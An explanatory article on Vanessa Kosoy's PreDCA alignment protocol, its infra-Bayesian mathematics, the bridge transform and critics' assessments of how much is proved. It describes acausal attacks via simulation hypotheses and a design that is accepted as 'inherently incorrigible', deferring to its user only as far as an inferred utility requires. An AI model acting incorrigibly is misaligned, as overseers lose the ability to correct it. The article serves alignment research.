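# The PreDCA alignment protocol: what is proved, what is conjectured, and how critics rate the gap

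## What PreDCA proposes and what it is built on

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is a proposed design for an artificial intelligence that works out who its user is, infers what that user wants, and acts on the result. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in 2022. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The AI holds hypotheses about the whole universe, including the time before the AI was switched on. In each hypothesis, it looks for the agents that could have prevented its existence, selects the user from among them, and infers the user's goals from the user's actions. PreDCA has no channel through which people report what they want, such as a reward signal. Many other alignment schemes have one and must stop the AI from tampering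 with it.

Kosoy has specified the quantity such an AI should maximise but not an algorithm for maximising it, as she notes in her status article, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The specification builds on two theories she developed with Alexander Appel. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of belief and decision for an agent whose world is too large for it to model. Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends that theory to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

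### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The usual theoretical model of a learning agent is Bayesian. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a probability distribution over what it might observe, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. If the true environment is on the list, theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions converge to what actually happens. Kosoy said on the alignment podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021) that this guarantee no longer holds when the true environment is not on the list. Learning theorists call this nonrealizability, and she regards it as normal for any agent in the real world.

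Her reason is that an agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be simpler than the agent. The world is more complex than that, because it contains the agent, the computer it runs on, and other agents at least as complicated. Some of those agents may be predicting its choices, and if it could fully simulate its predictor, it would be simulating itself simulating the predictor, without end. Every hypothesis a Bayesian agent can entertain describes a computationally simple world, so it falsely assigns probability one to the world being simple, and no evidence can change a probability of one.

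An agent's inability to represent one part of the world can also spoil its predictions about other parts. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to represent. The agent may fail to learn that the even bits are zero, because the mismatch on the odd bits can push its weights towards the wrong hypothesis about the even ones, as Kosoy explained to Filan in a second interview a year later, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

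Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent leave the probabilities of the odd bits unspecified, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The hypothesis "the even bits are zero" becomes the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are zero, whatever they imply about the odd ones. Every hypothesis is now a set of this kind, and each set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent still has a prior over hypotheses and still learns which ones fit its observations. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over the distributions in the set, as if an adversary chose the distribution.

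An example with a single bit shows how this differs from ordinary caution. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that the probability of a one lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Someone offers it a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if the bit is one, and another for 0.60 that pays 1 if the bit is zero. In the worst case for the ticket on one, the probability of a one is 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.10. In the worst case for the ticket on zero, the probability of a zero is 0.55 and the expected loss is 0.05. The agent buys neither. A Bayesian who averaged over the interval would assign 0.375 to a one and 0.625 to a zero, and would buy the ticket on zero. Averaging replaces ignorance with a single probability, and someone better informed can exploit the bets that follow from it.

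In return, if the true distribution lies anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility cannot fall below the worst-case value it planned for, since the truth is one of the cases it took the minimum over. This condition is much weaker than requiring the agent to have the exact true distribution among its hypotheses, because the set can be enormous and can include processes that no computer could reproduce.

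Decision theorists and economists had used convex sets of distributions to represent belief for decades, and Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent of her and Appel's rule for updating on evidence. She and Appel gave it a different mathematical form and connected it to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting. It is less settled whether planning for the worst case is the correct rule. In a later comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mentions a conjecture that would derive the worst-case rule from axioms, and says a proof would do much to allay the doubts.

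### Convex sets with missing probability

The physicalist theory needs a slightly more general object. Let X be a finite set of possibilities. A contribution on X assigns each possibility x a number θ(x) ≥ 0 such that the numbers sum to at most one. It is a probability distribution from which some of the probability may be missing. A belief is then a closed convex set Θ of contributions, with the further condition that whenever a contribution belongs to Θ, every smaller one does too. If at least one member sums to exactly one, Kosoy and Appel call the set an ultradistribution. They measure outcomes by loss where the earlier theory used utility, so the worst case is now a maximum. For a loss function f, the expected loss under Θ is

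Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) f(x).

Allowing probability to be missing lets the agent represent counterfactuals. To consider the counterfactual in which a program that outputs 0 or 1 outputs 0, the agent keeps only the contributions in Θ that put no weight on 1. If the agent had Knightian uncertainty about the output, Θ still contains a contribution with its full weight on 0, so no probability is missing from the counterfactual belief. If the agent was instead sure that each output had probability one half, each remaining contribution has a total weight of at most one half, and the missing probability adds no loss.

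That matters most when the program is the agent itself. An agent that assigned a definite probability to its own next action would rate improbable actions as nearly free of loss, merely because little probability remains after the "what if". So the agent has to keep Knightian uncertainty about what it will do, and about any other program whose behaviour it wants to imagine being different. PreDCA has to evaluate what would happen if each candidate for the user had behaved otherwise, so the theory needs sets of distributions there too, rather than single ones.

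### A world with no privileged place for the agent

In the classical picture of an AI, which Kosoy and Appel call the Cartesian framework, the agent is separate from its environment, sending it actions and receiving observations from it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has this form. Its hypotheses have to predict the agent's observations, which the laws of physics alone do not do, because they describe particles or fields. A Cartesian agent also needs bridge rules that translate the physical state into observations, such as the pixels of its own camera.

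Bridge rules are long, and they distort the agent's sense of what is simple. In conversation with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over the agent's camera. The agent can describe this very briefly as "all pixels are black", so supposing that the constants of physics change whenever all the pixels go black adds hardly any complexity to its hypothesis. A physicist would dismiss that hypothesis at once, because one covered camera is nothing special when viewed from outside the agent.

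Another defect of the Cartesian framework is that an agent defines everything by its own stream of experience, so it cannot formulate the question of what brought it into existence. PreDCA needs the AI to consider that question, because the AI identifies its user as someone who could have prevented it from existing.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore describes the world from outside. A physicalist hypothesis has the following parts.

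- A set R of programs and a set Σ of possible outputs. Every way of assigning an output to each program is one "computational universe", and Γ is the set of all of them. With two programs that each output a single bit, Γ has four elements.
- A set Φ of possible physical states, or whole histories, of the universe. Each hypothesis brings its own Φ, so one may speak of particles and another of quantum fields.
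- An ultradistribution Θ on pairs drawn from Γ and Φ, which is a joint belief about what programs output and what the physical world is like.

Kosoy includes Γ because no agent knows the output of every program, even though mathematics determines those outputs. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but Kosoy lets the hypothesis assign them one on the grounds that the agent will never see evidence either way.

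The joint belief links physical facts to computational ones. When a computer displays the result of a calculation, the number on the screen is a physical fact and the program's output is a computational one, and a good hypothesis connects them. An operation called the bridge transform uses such connections to derive which programs the universe runs. The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for itself in the same way. Wherever a hypothesis has the universe running that code on some input, the agent would observe that input. The agent thus derives the boundary between itself and the world from each hypothesis.

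Kosoy and Appel worked all this out for finite sets and a fixed time horizon. The prior over physicalist hypotheses should favour simple ones, but their article does not define it. Kosoy told Filan that a suitable definition is not hard to imagine.

### The protocol in outline

PreDCA runs the same procedure on every hypothesis in the AI's prior.

1. Find the programs that the universe runs according to the hypothesis, using the bridge transform.
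2. Find which of those programs are agents, and which utility function each one pursues. A measure of intelligence that Kosoy writes as g serves for both.
3. Find the precursors among the agents. An agent is a precursor if there is some policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act, such that the AI's source code would never have run had the agent followed it.
4. Classify the precursors and pick out the user.
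5. Discard the hypothesis if it contains a precursor that looks malign, for example a powerful agent that is neither human nor animal nor an earlier AI. Such a hypothesis probably places the AI inside a simulation whose operator wants to steer it.
6. Combine the utility functions of the users found in the remaining hypotheses and choose the policy that does best on the combination.

For an AI that an engineer starts up in an office, the precursors would include the engineer, a colleague who could have unplugged it in time, and many people and animals further back. The 2022 post began with the aim of serving the human precursors collectively. Kosoy then added a way to single out one user as the precursor in closest causal contact with the AI, so the protocol relies less on the classification in the fourth step.

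Precursors come before the AI by construction, and the AI serves the goals they had before it existed. If it later changed its user's desires, the changed desires would not count, so it gains nothing by manipulating anyone. This is one of the design's main attractions, and it depends on the third step finding the right agents.

### How the proposal developed

Kosoy and Appel had published the basic theory in a series of posts by March 2021, when Filan interviewed Kosoy about them. Their article on infra-Bayesian physicalism followed in late 2021. Kosoy presented PreDCA in 2022, first in a post and then in a recorded talk, where she described it as a collection of pieces at different stages of completion. Tamsin Leake and Martín Soto each explained the protocol in writing. Leake kept most of the formulas, and Soto wrote for readers who knew alignment research but no infra-Bayesianism.

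In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and reformulated several steps. Undated edits to the article later renamed it Computational Superimitation and renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism Formal Computational Realism. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from April 2025, revises the underlying theory. Work on convex sets has also continued separately from the protocol. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which Kosoy lists with Appel as first author, studies learners whose models attach a convex set of distributions to each decision.

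### Four grades of support

The pieces of PreDCA differ a great deal in how firmly they stand, and four grades are enough to sort them.

| Grade | What exists | Example from PreDCA |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A published proof | The bridge transform exists for every physicalist hypothesis on finite sets |
| Defined | A formal definition that no theorem yet validates | What makes an agent a precursor |
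| Conjectured | A stated claim without a proof | Two physicalist agents in close contact, with compatible priors, come to compatible beliefs |
| Informal | An argument in prose | Telling human precursors from malign ones |

"Defined" is the easiest grade to mistake for something stronger. Although a definition cannot be false, it can capture the wrong thing. The definition of a precursor is precise enough to calculate with in a small example, but nobody has proved that it picks out the agents a person would recognise as the AI's makers.

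The grades for individual steps also do not add up to a grade for the whole protocol, because each step of PreDCA takes the previous step's output as its input. A theorem about the bridge transform guarantees properties of the list of running programs, but it does not guarantee that the next step will identify a human in that list or infer that person's wishes correctly. An error there would carry through to the utility function that the AI maximises. A proof about the whole protocol would have to cover the connections between the steps as well as the steps themselves.

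Even that proof would be conditional. Kosoy compares alignment proofs to those in computer security, where a provably secure protocol can still fail because someone used a birthday as a password. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she writes that a proof reduces the question of whether an AI is safe to whether the proof's assumptions hold in the machine engineers actually build. She expects the protocol to go from an informal model to a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, such as unlimited computing power, and then to one that people could conceivably implement if they had a century to do it. In 2023 she placed it in the informal phase.

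## How Kosoy and her critics rate the gap

Nobody in the debate about PreDCA thinks it is ready to build. Kosoy and her critics disagree about how much of the missing work is mathematics that can be solved with enough effort, how much needs ideas that no one has yet, and whether a finished theory would apply to the AI systems that companies make. Many of the published assessments are about Kosoy's research programme as a whole or about infra-Bayesianism, and one of that theory's most thorough critics chose not to study PreDCA closely.

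### The guarantee first, then the algorithm

Kosoy has called PreDCA the most promising direction she knows and an informal demonstration of what infra-Bayesian physicalism could do. In 2025 she still described the protocol, by then renamed Physicalist Superimitation, as her best guess about how to create aligned AI. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she is fairly optimistic that her programme leads to a solution, but she finds it much harder to say whether the solution will come soon enough, and she says most of the work remains to be done.

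Kosoy's defence of the protocol depends on her view that researchers should work out exactly which mathematical property would make an algorithm safe before they look for the algorithm. One candidate is a regret bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a learning agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy expects knowing the property to make the search easier, because researchers can check proposed algorithms against it.

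Kosoy told Soto in late 2022 that there are two ways to get an algorithm with the needed guarantees. She believes deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, already has guarantees of this kind, though nobody knows what they are. Researchers could work out what they are and then change the method until it guarantees what they want, or they could design a different algorithm. She expected either to be challenging, but the progress theorists had already made gave her some hope.

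Learning theory has smaller precedents. Theorists can prove that a support vector machine, a standard tool for sorting data into classes, converges to the best hypothesis of the type it can represent. They have similar proofs for some agents that learn to act in small environments. Kosoy expects the kind of advanced AI she has in mind to come with a similar statement that mathematicians have proved, or at least have good grounds to conjecture.

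David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as his mentor, and in 2023 he wrote a long, mostly critical assessment of it. He also uses chess to illustrate why someone might start from an ideal. The best possible player would follow minimax, which examines every continuation and assumes the best reply from each side. No computer could run it, but it is easy to prove that it never falls for scholar's mate, a four-move trap. Since Garry Kasparov and the chess program AlphaZero both play roughly like minimax, we can predict that they won't fall for it either. Predicting this from Kasparov's neurons would be far harder. Kosoy hopes that theorems about ideal agents will carry over to powerful AI in the same way.

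Kosoy also argues for developing the whole theory, not only the parts with an obvious bearing on safety. Her reasoning is that an AI lacking some aspect of intelligent agency that people do not understand is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous AIs. If the AI has that aspect, its designers do not know why it behaves as it does, and it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and a large unexplained influence is likely to make the AI miss it. This is a reason to want a complete theory if one accepts that only a very capable AI could protect humanity, but it is no guide to how long completing the theory would take.

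A "complete" theory, in Kosoy's sense, can still have open problems. In 2025 she compared what she wants to information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems, and to computational complexity theory, which is rigorous and useful although its most famous conjectures remain open.

### The weaknesses Kosoy lists herself

Soon after she outlined PreDCA, Kosoy named three main concerns about it. Her first is that the definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes. More informal analysis might find some of them, but she thinks real confidence requires mathematical research on physicalism, particularly on how several agents interact within it. Matolcsi found only the most preliminary results about games among infra-Bayesian agents.

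Her next concern was the classifier that separates human precursors from malign ones. She had no concrete plan for building it, since it would need knowledge from outside computer science, such as a rough model of the human brain. In late 2022 she told Soto that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. Instead, the AI would look for agents in close enough causal contact with it and discard any hypothesis that contained no such agent or more than one. She also thought malign hypotheses might not need separate handling if her agreement conjecture is true and the AI's beliefs converge to ones compatible with the user's.

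The gap is thus no longer mainly a missing piece of neuroscience but an unproved conjecture. That is an improvement for mathematicians, who can try to prove it. But the protocol now depends more heavily on that one conjecture, and Kosoy told a questioner that settling its exact assumptions was future work.

The last item on her list is what she calls inherent incorrigibility. Once the AI is confident it has found the right user, it will defer to that user only as far as the inferred utility function requires. No theorem would remove this concern, because it follows from the protocol working as designed. Kosoy doubts that anyone has defined corrigibility well enough to say what solving it would mean, and she hopes tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would reduce the danger.

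In her 2022 talk, which presented the version labelled "informal PreDCA", Kosoy also showed a chart of the protocol's pieces. Leake reports that green marked pieces with some progress and purple marked pieces with less, so a green piece was not necessarily proved.

### Critics who want it to work

Leake's written summary of that talk, on which Kosoy gave feedback, concludes that PreDCA is very promising. Leake values physicalism as a way to describe formally how agents relate to one another. Leake also likes the protocol's ambition, because a weak but safe AI would not stop a careless company from building a dangerous one six months later, whereas an AI that acts on human values at large scale might. The summary also reports Kosoy's claim that hers is the only approach she knows with some defence against acausal attacks, in which a distant agent influences an AI just by giving it reason to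 believe that it lives in that agent's simulation. Even if PreDCA is not a full solution, Leake expects several of its parts to be useful elsewhere.

Part of this optimism comes from Leake's suggestion that engineers could give the protocol's formulas to an AI as they stand, and that the AI would work out what it needs to know about them. A commenter asked how that could work when the formulas contain Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object), which no algorithm can compute in general. The reply was that the AI would make increasingly informed guesses.

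A questioner under Kosoy's 2022 post similarly read PreDCA as an objective that could be wrapped around a superintelligence of any design, and worried that harmful optimisation might arise inside the shortcuts the AI used to update its hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the AI's learning algorithm would converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability, as a mathematical fact, and that the AI would not be a collection of clever shortcuts. The questioner accepted this and said the worry had come mainly from misunderstanding this point.

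Her answer resolves the objection but adds to the work that remains. If PreDCA were a wrapper, finishing it would only require finishing its definitions. On Kosoy's account, the learning algorithm inside it must also have a proved or well-supported guarantee, and nobody has such an algorithm yet.

In his 2022 critique, a companion to his explanation of the protocol, Soto is more positive about PreDCA's aim but less optimistic about its chances of success. He calls it probably the most serious attempt at making something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition viable. Coherent Extrapolated Volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. One of Leake's commenters disputed the comparison, arguing that PreDCA would infer a coherent set of goals from the flawed reasoning of an actual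 brain, without extrapolating to what a wiser person would want.

Soto thinks PreDCA stands out from other proposals because it is concrete. Many researchers hope to leave the hardest decisions to a future humanity that has more time to think. Kosoy, as he understands her, believes that some choices will become permanent anyway and that only a watertight theory of agency is good enough, so she relies entirely on one mathematical formalisation. Soto admits that his criticism may be unfair to PreDCA, since a concrete plan has visible steps and is therefore easier to criticise. But the plan works only if every step works. He gives no probabilities, but as an illustration, a plan with five steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of working, would succeed about a third of the time.

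He thinks the method for finding which computations the universe runs may find something else. He also objects that the theory does not let an AI treat any computation as bad. He thinks both problems need theoretical breakthroughs, because they arise from the core of the framework and a patch would spoil the simplicity that makes it attractive. He considers a breakthrough on the first unlikely, though he calls this guess very speculative. His main worry is that the AI must still search an enormous space of hypotheses and weed out the malign ones, which could be as hard as the alignment problem PreDCA set out to solve.

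Soto conceded some points after Kosoy replied to him at length. He had argued that attacks on the AI were too varied for any human-made procedure to eliminate. She replied that cryptographic protocols withstand every possible attack, given their assumptions, although the space of attacks is vast. He agreed that variety alone does not make defence impossible. He also accepted her answer to an example in which the theory seemed to confuse two different programs. His published critique therefore overstates how much they disagreed by the end of the conversation. But her comparison supports only the possibility of a proof. Cryptographers have actual proofs, subject to conjectures about which problems are hard to compute, while Kosoy described her own case as informal arguments that she hoped to turn gradually into a theorem.

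### Who can check the mathematics

Few people can judge whether either of them is right. In January 2021, adamShimi tried to explain the original theory to other alignment researchers in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, where he described Kosoy and Appel's posts as really dense and hard to understand fully. He thought the two were very good at giving the intuition behind each idea, and attributed the difficulty to the theory's complexity and a textbook-like presentation full of advanced mathematics.

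Two years later, Matolcsi reported Kosoy's estimate that three people in the world fully understood those posts. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is harder still. It routinely uses sets of sets of computations, probability distributions over those, and convex sets of such distributions. Matolcsi struggled greatly to calculate even the simplest toy example, though he was better prepared than most alignment researchers.

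People who tried to assess the work have acknowledged that they do not fully understand it. Leake, while summarising PreDCA, admits to being unclear about exactly what an infra-Bayesian belief looks like. A reader of Kosoy's outline asked her for an example of an agent that meets the definition of a precursor, saying they did not yet understand all the maths. Another commenter disputed the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has predicted your choice. After Kosoy answered in detail, the commenter replied that they could not respond to many of her technical points and did not plan to study the theory deeply.

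The theory's difficulty matters because so much of PreDCA consists of untested definitions, and the usual way to test a definition is for many people to try it on examples. Difficulty is not evidence that the theory is wrong, but readers who have tried examples have found mistakes. Leake's summary at first reversed an inequality in the formula for inferring an agent's goals, which would have made the goals an agent served well look improbable. A reader noticed, and Leake traced the error to translating Kosoy's losses into utilities. Another reader showed that a conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, about how far an agent's behaviour determines its utility function, was false as stated. Kosoy agreed and suggested repairs.

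Kosoy has tried to bring more people into the work. A series of video lectures now accompanies the article, and she says there are still more open problems ready to work on than competent researchers.

### Many definitions and few theorems

Matolcsi did spend months on the theory, and his complaint is different. He had expected from the long mathematical posts that it would solve a large part of the problems listed in their introductions. Instead he found many definitions, some conjectures, and very few results of the form "infra-Bayesian agents provably have this good property, and AIXI does not". AIXI is the natural comparison because Kosoy's programme starts from its defects. He judged the theory's progress on each problem as follows.

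| Problem | Matolcsi's judgement in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The ideal agent needs an uncomputable prior and learns extremely slowly | Kosoy's theory does not try to address this yet |
| Some actions are irreversible, and the agent can learn that only by taking them | It needs a separate theory, for which Kosoy had only unexplored ideas |
| The true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses | An improvement on classical theory, of unclear size |
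| Several infra-Bayesian agents play against one another | Only the most preliminary results |
| Something in the world predicts the agent's choices | Handled well, with a counterexample that looks minor |
| The agent should judge simplicity from outside, not from its own viewpoint | A promising attempt, without proofs |
| The agent may wrongly conclude that it lives in a simulation | The best-known route to that conclusion is closed, but there may be others |
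| The agent's values may lose their meaning when its model of the world changes | An elegant answer, if everything valuable is a computation |

He thought this was respectable output for essentially two people working for a few years. But he saw no strong evidence that infra-Bayesianism is an especially good place to look for answers, and he believed Kosoy agreed that there was none yet. So he advised newcomers to try the problems their own way before reading her solutions.

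Matolcsi judged physicalism more harshly. Its agents obey the monotonicity principle, so their loss never rises when the universe runs more computations, and they cannot regard anything as worse than its absence. He thought an agent that would accept a world of torment for the sake of one ice cream was worse than one that kills everybody. He could see no way to remove the principle without changing the whole machinery, and concluded that physicalism was basically a failed framework. A commenter agreed that the flaw was fatal for alignment, but suggested that the theory might still succeed as an account of capable agents if Kosoy stopped trying to make it explain values too.

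Matolcsi says he avoided looking deeply into PreDCA because it would put a physicalist agent in charge of the world. His rejection of the protocol is therefore only as strong as the objection to monotonicity. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) attempts to develop a version of the theory without that principle, which he asked for at the end of his assessment. If it succeeds, it will remove his main reason for dismissing PreDCA but not his complaint about the shortage of theorems.

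Kosoy did not claim to have answers to all his objections. He quotes her as saying that some of her replies might turn out completely wrong and the objections completely right. She thought working out the mathematics would usually settle such questions better than philosophical argument, given how little anyone understood so far.

### Too slow, or aimed at the wrong machines

Even a sound theory might come too late. In July 2022, Nate Soares reviewed the main approaches to alignment in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He focused on a scenario he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to many new domains but the good behaviour its trainers instilled does not. At the time, Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Kosoy's work, and he says its funding follows his own view of what is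 promising.

Soares thinks that most approaches avoid this problem or assume it away, and he counts Kosoy among the few who are trying to tackle it. If her research succeeded on its own terms, he would expect to understand better how to aim a mind at a chosen goal, even after a sharp left turn. But at the pace of the previous decade, he expects this type of research to take a century to yield enough understanding to align such minds. Early breakthroughs might shorten that, as might having fifty people work on it instead of three to six. Soares warns that his treatment of Kosoy is especially cursory, and he does not discuss PreDCA. His estimate of a century is for a style of research, and he made it before the protocol had received much scrutiny.

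In 2025, Kosoy thought the decisive period was more likely than not over fifteen years away. She thought two years would be too short for any method to make a noticeable difference. Fifteen years would be enough only if the work goes several times faster than Soares expected, which is why she has put so much effort into recruiting.

Other critics question whether the theory would apply even if it came in time. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's 2022 survey of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, gives their opinions on each approach, many of them loosely held. In comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, Larsen put the chance that work in logic, mathematics and decision theory proves useful for aligning advanced AI at under 10 per cent, and Lifland was sceptical for similar reasons. The estimate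 is for this kind of work in general, not PreDCA specifically.

Larsen and Lifland also discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which an AI tries to maximise a human's reward while only the human knows what that reward is. Larsen was about 95 per cent confident that deep learning will scale up to human-level AI, and Lifland more than 80 per cent. If it does, Larsen argued, the hard part is getting a deep learning system to try to maximise the human's reward at all. PreDCA also specifies what an AI should maximise, so the objection applies to it too. Kosoy would answer that she is looking for an algorithm whose goal is part of its specification, and that a theory of deep learning might show how to modify today's methods so that they have such a goal.

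Matolcsi doubts both of those routes. He asks whether a better mathematical understanding of ideal agents would have helped the British generals predict Napoleon, or helped Napoleon's schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. Napoleon had goals and learned from evidence, so he approximated an ideal agent in a weak sense, but in practice he was a bundle of rules of thumb. Matolcsi expects the first dangerous AIs to be bundles of stranger rules. This directly challenges his own chess example, in which the ideal was useful because strong players come close to it. Whether understanding ideal agents would help with AI depends on how close powerful systems will come to them by the time they are dangerous, and neither he nor Kosoy has a measurement of that.

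In a 2025 exchange with Kosoy, a researcher argued that infra-Bayesianism could compete with large language models only as a modest change to how engineers train them, perhaps one that makes them more cautious about unfamiliar situations, and that few of the theorems would then apply. He added that methods whose hypotheses people can inspect would not soon match huge opaque networks at predicting text. Kosoy replied that she was not trying to compete with language models, because she does not regard a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. She also declined to discuss practical implementations in public, saying that the information could be hazardous. Her critic agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency, but said that the conversation could not go much further. Her caution may be justified, but it means that outsiders have to judge the theory's practical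 relevance without her best evidence for it.

The reviews that readers later added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* include warmer assessments. One reviewer called Kosoy's programme underrated and predicted that its standing would rise. The reviewer pointed out that many people hope to automate alignment research with AI but few have thought hard about what the automated researchers should work on, and that Kosoy's list of problems is one possible answer. Automating the research would also affect Soares's estimate of a century, which assumed a handful of human researchers. A commenter, who like the reviewer was judging the programme rather than the protocol, replied that theory of this sort is overrated as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction, compared with agendas that rely on automating research.

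Marcus Ogren, who discloses that he is Kosoy's spouse, thinks that some variant of the protocol could, given enough time, become a provably aligned AI under assumptions about human psychology. He sees its main importance as a proof of concept for the theory behind it. He considers it far more likely that other researchers will borrow single components and use them in an improvised way. That is close to Leake's view and sets a lower standard than Kosoy's, because a component can be useful without any theorem about the whole protocol.

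### The steps on which they part

Disagreement about PreDCA itself begins at its first step, finding the computations that the universe runs, where Soto doubts that the bridge transform picks out the right programs. The next step is inferring the user's goals, and the dispute there is over whether an AI should serve a utility function drawn from a person's actual behaviour. The definition of a precursor has drawn less criticism. Kosoy lists it first among her own concerns, but Soto does not raise it.

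Kosoy and her critics disagree most about malign hypotheses. Kosoy expects a theorem to exclude them, whereas Soto feared that the search would be too large for any procedure to remove them. A proof of the agreement conjecture under realistic assumptions would largely settle this dispute. Matolcsi's objection to monotonicity concerns the last step, acting on the utility function, and whether it holds depends on the revised theory of 2025. The concern about incorrigibility would remain after any such revision, since Kosoy accepts incorrigibility as a property of the design. Soares's doubts about speed and Larsen's about deep learning concern the later step from a finished protocol to a machine that runs it.

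## Finding which computations the universe runs

PreDCA first determines which programs the universe runs under each hypothesis about the world. Kosoy and Appel have proved more about this step than about any other. The bridge transform, which performs the step, has a two-line definition, and they prove its properties in a series of propositions numbered up to 2.17 in their article.

### A program runs if its output makes a physical difference

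Kosoy explained the idea to Filan as a comparison of two counterfactuals, one in which a program outputs 0 and one in which it outputs 1. If the hypothesis implies that the physical world would certainly differ between them, the universe runs the program. If the physical world would look the same in both, the hypothesis gives no reason to think the universe runs it.

An agent uses the same test to look for its own code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, it compares the world in which, given a red room as input, its code answers "lift the left hand" with the world in which the code answers "lift the right hand". If the worlds differ, the hypothesis predicts a red room. PreDCA applies this test to every program, including those that might be the user.

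The formal version starts from a physicalist hypothesis Θ, a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe, which gives an output for every program, and x is a physical state. The bridge transform adds a set α of the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the physical state settles that output and the program counts as realized. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses 7 × 9 as an example. Members of α can give different answers only if nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody can have typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

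The set α can also describe cases between running and not running. For two programs that each output one bit, α = {00, 11} means the physical state determines that the outputs are equal, but not whether they are 0 or 1.

Definition 1.1 in Kosoy and Appel's article says which contributions θ on triples (y, α, x) belong to the transform Br(Θ). There are two conditions:

- supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, where elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) with y ∈ α. In words, θ puts weight only on triples in which the actual computational universe is one of those left open.
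- pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ. In words, replace each y by s(y), delete the weight wherever s(y) falls outside α, and then forget α. The original hypothesis must allow the result.

The function s represents any way of changing the outputs of programs. If the physical state leaves an output open according to α, the hypothesis must also allow the same physical state with a different output. So s can change the outputs freely as long as it preserves the facts that Kosoy and Appel call "known by physics".

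Suppose that, under the hypothesis, a calculator's screen shows the output of a one-bit program, with Knightian uncertainty about which output that is. Take the triple in which the output is 0, the screen shows 0 and α = {0, 1}. Changing the output to 1 while the screen still shows 0 gives a combination that the hypothesis rules out, so the triple fails. With α = {0}, the changed output lies outside α, so the definition deletes its weight and no conflict remains. The program must therefore be running. If x were instead the colour of a wall unrelated to the program, α = {0, 1} would also pass.

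### When the physical evidence is partial

A program's output often only changes the probabilities of physical outcomes. Proposition 2.6 covers a single program with two possible outputs, each giving a known probability distribution over those outcomes, when the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The maximum probability that the program is unrealized is then one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each outcome.

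Suppose there are two physical outcomes, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) under output 0 and (0.3, 0.7) under output 1. The distance between these distributions is half the sum of the differences, (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, so the program can be unrealized with probability at most 0.4.

The number comes from the overlap of the two distributions. Whatever the program outputs, the first outcome has a probability of at least 0.3 and the second at least 0.1, for a total of 0.4. The world can therefore reproduce both distributions exactly with a mixture of two processes. With probability 0.4, the outcome doesn't depend on the program's output, and the first outcome is three times as likely as the second. With probability 0.6, the first outcome occurs if the output is 0 and the second if it is 1. Proposition 2.5 shows that no mixture that reproduces both distributions can use the program's output less often.

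If the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the program certainly runs, as with the calculator. If they are identical, the distance is 0 and the probability that the program does not run can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Why the transform never rules a program out

The figure of 0.4 is an upper limit. The lower limit is always zero because α can be {y}, in which case the physical state settles the output of every program. Any tampering that changes y leads outside α, so the definition deletes it and the condition always holds. Every bridge transform therefore contains the possibility that all programs are running. Proposition 2.4 states the general rule that one may always shift weight from a set α to a smaller one, and so to a world in which physics settles more computational facts.

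Kosoy and Appel accept this one-sidedness because they want the transform to behave sensibly when a description of the world becomes more detailed. A hypothesis about tables and chairs may leave out a computation that appears when the same room is described in atoms, and the atoms may have unknown structure beneath them. If the transform had ruled out the computation based on the furniture alone, the finer description would contradict it. The drawback is the monotonicity principle, since an agent that prepares for the worst case cannot usefully want a program not to run if it can never rule out that the program is running.

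*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers a second version, the conservative bridge transform, which can express that a program is not running. It builds a new belief using only the contributions in the original transform that cannot shift any weight to larger sets α. This amounts to assuming that the universe runs only the programs the hypothesis requires.

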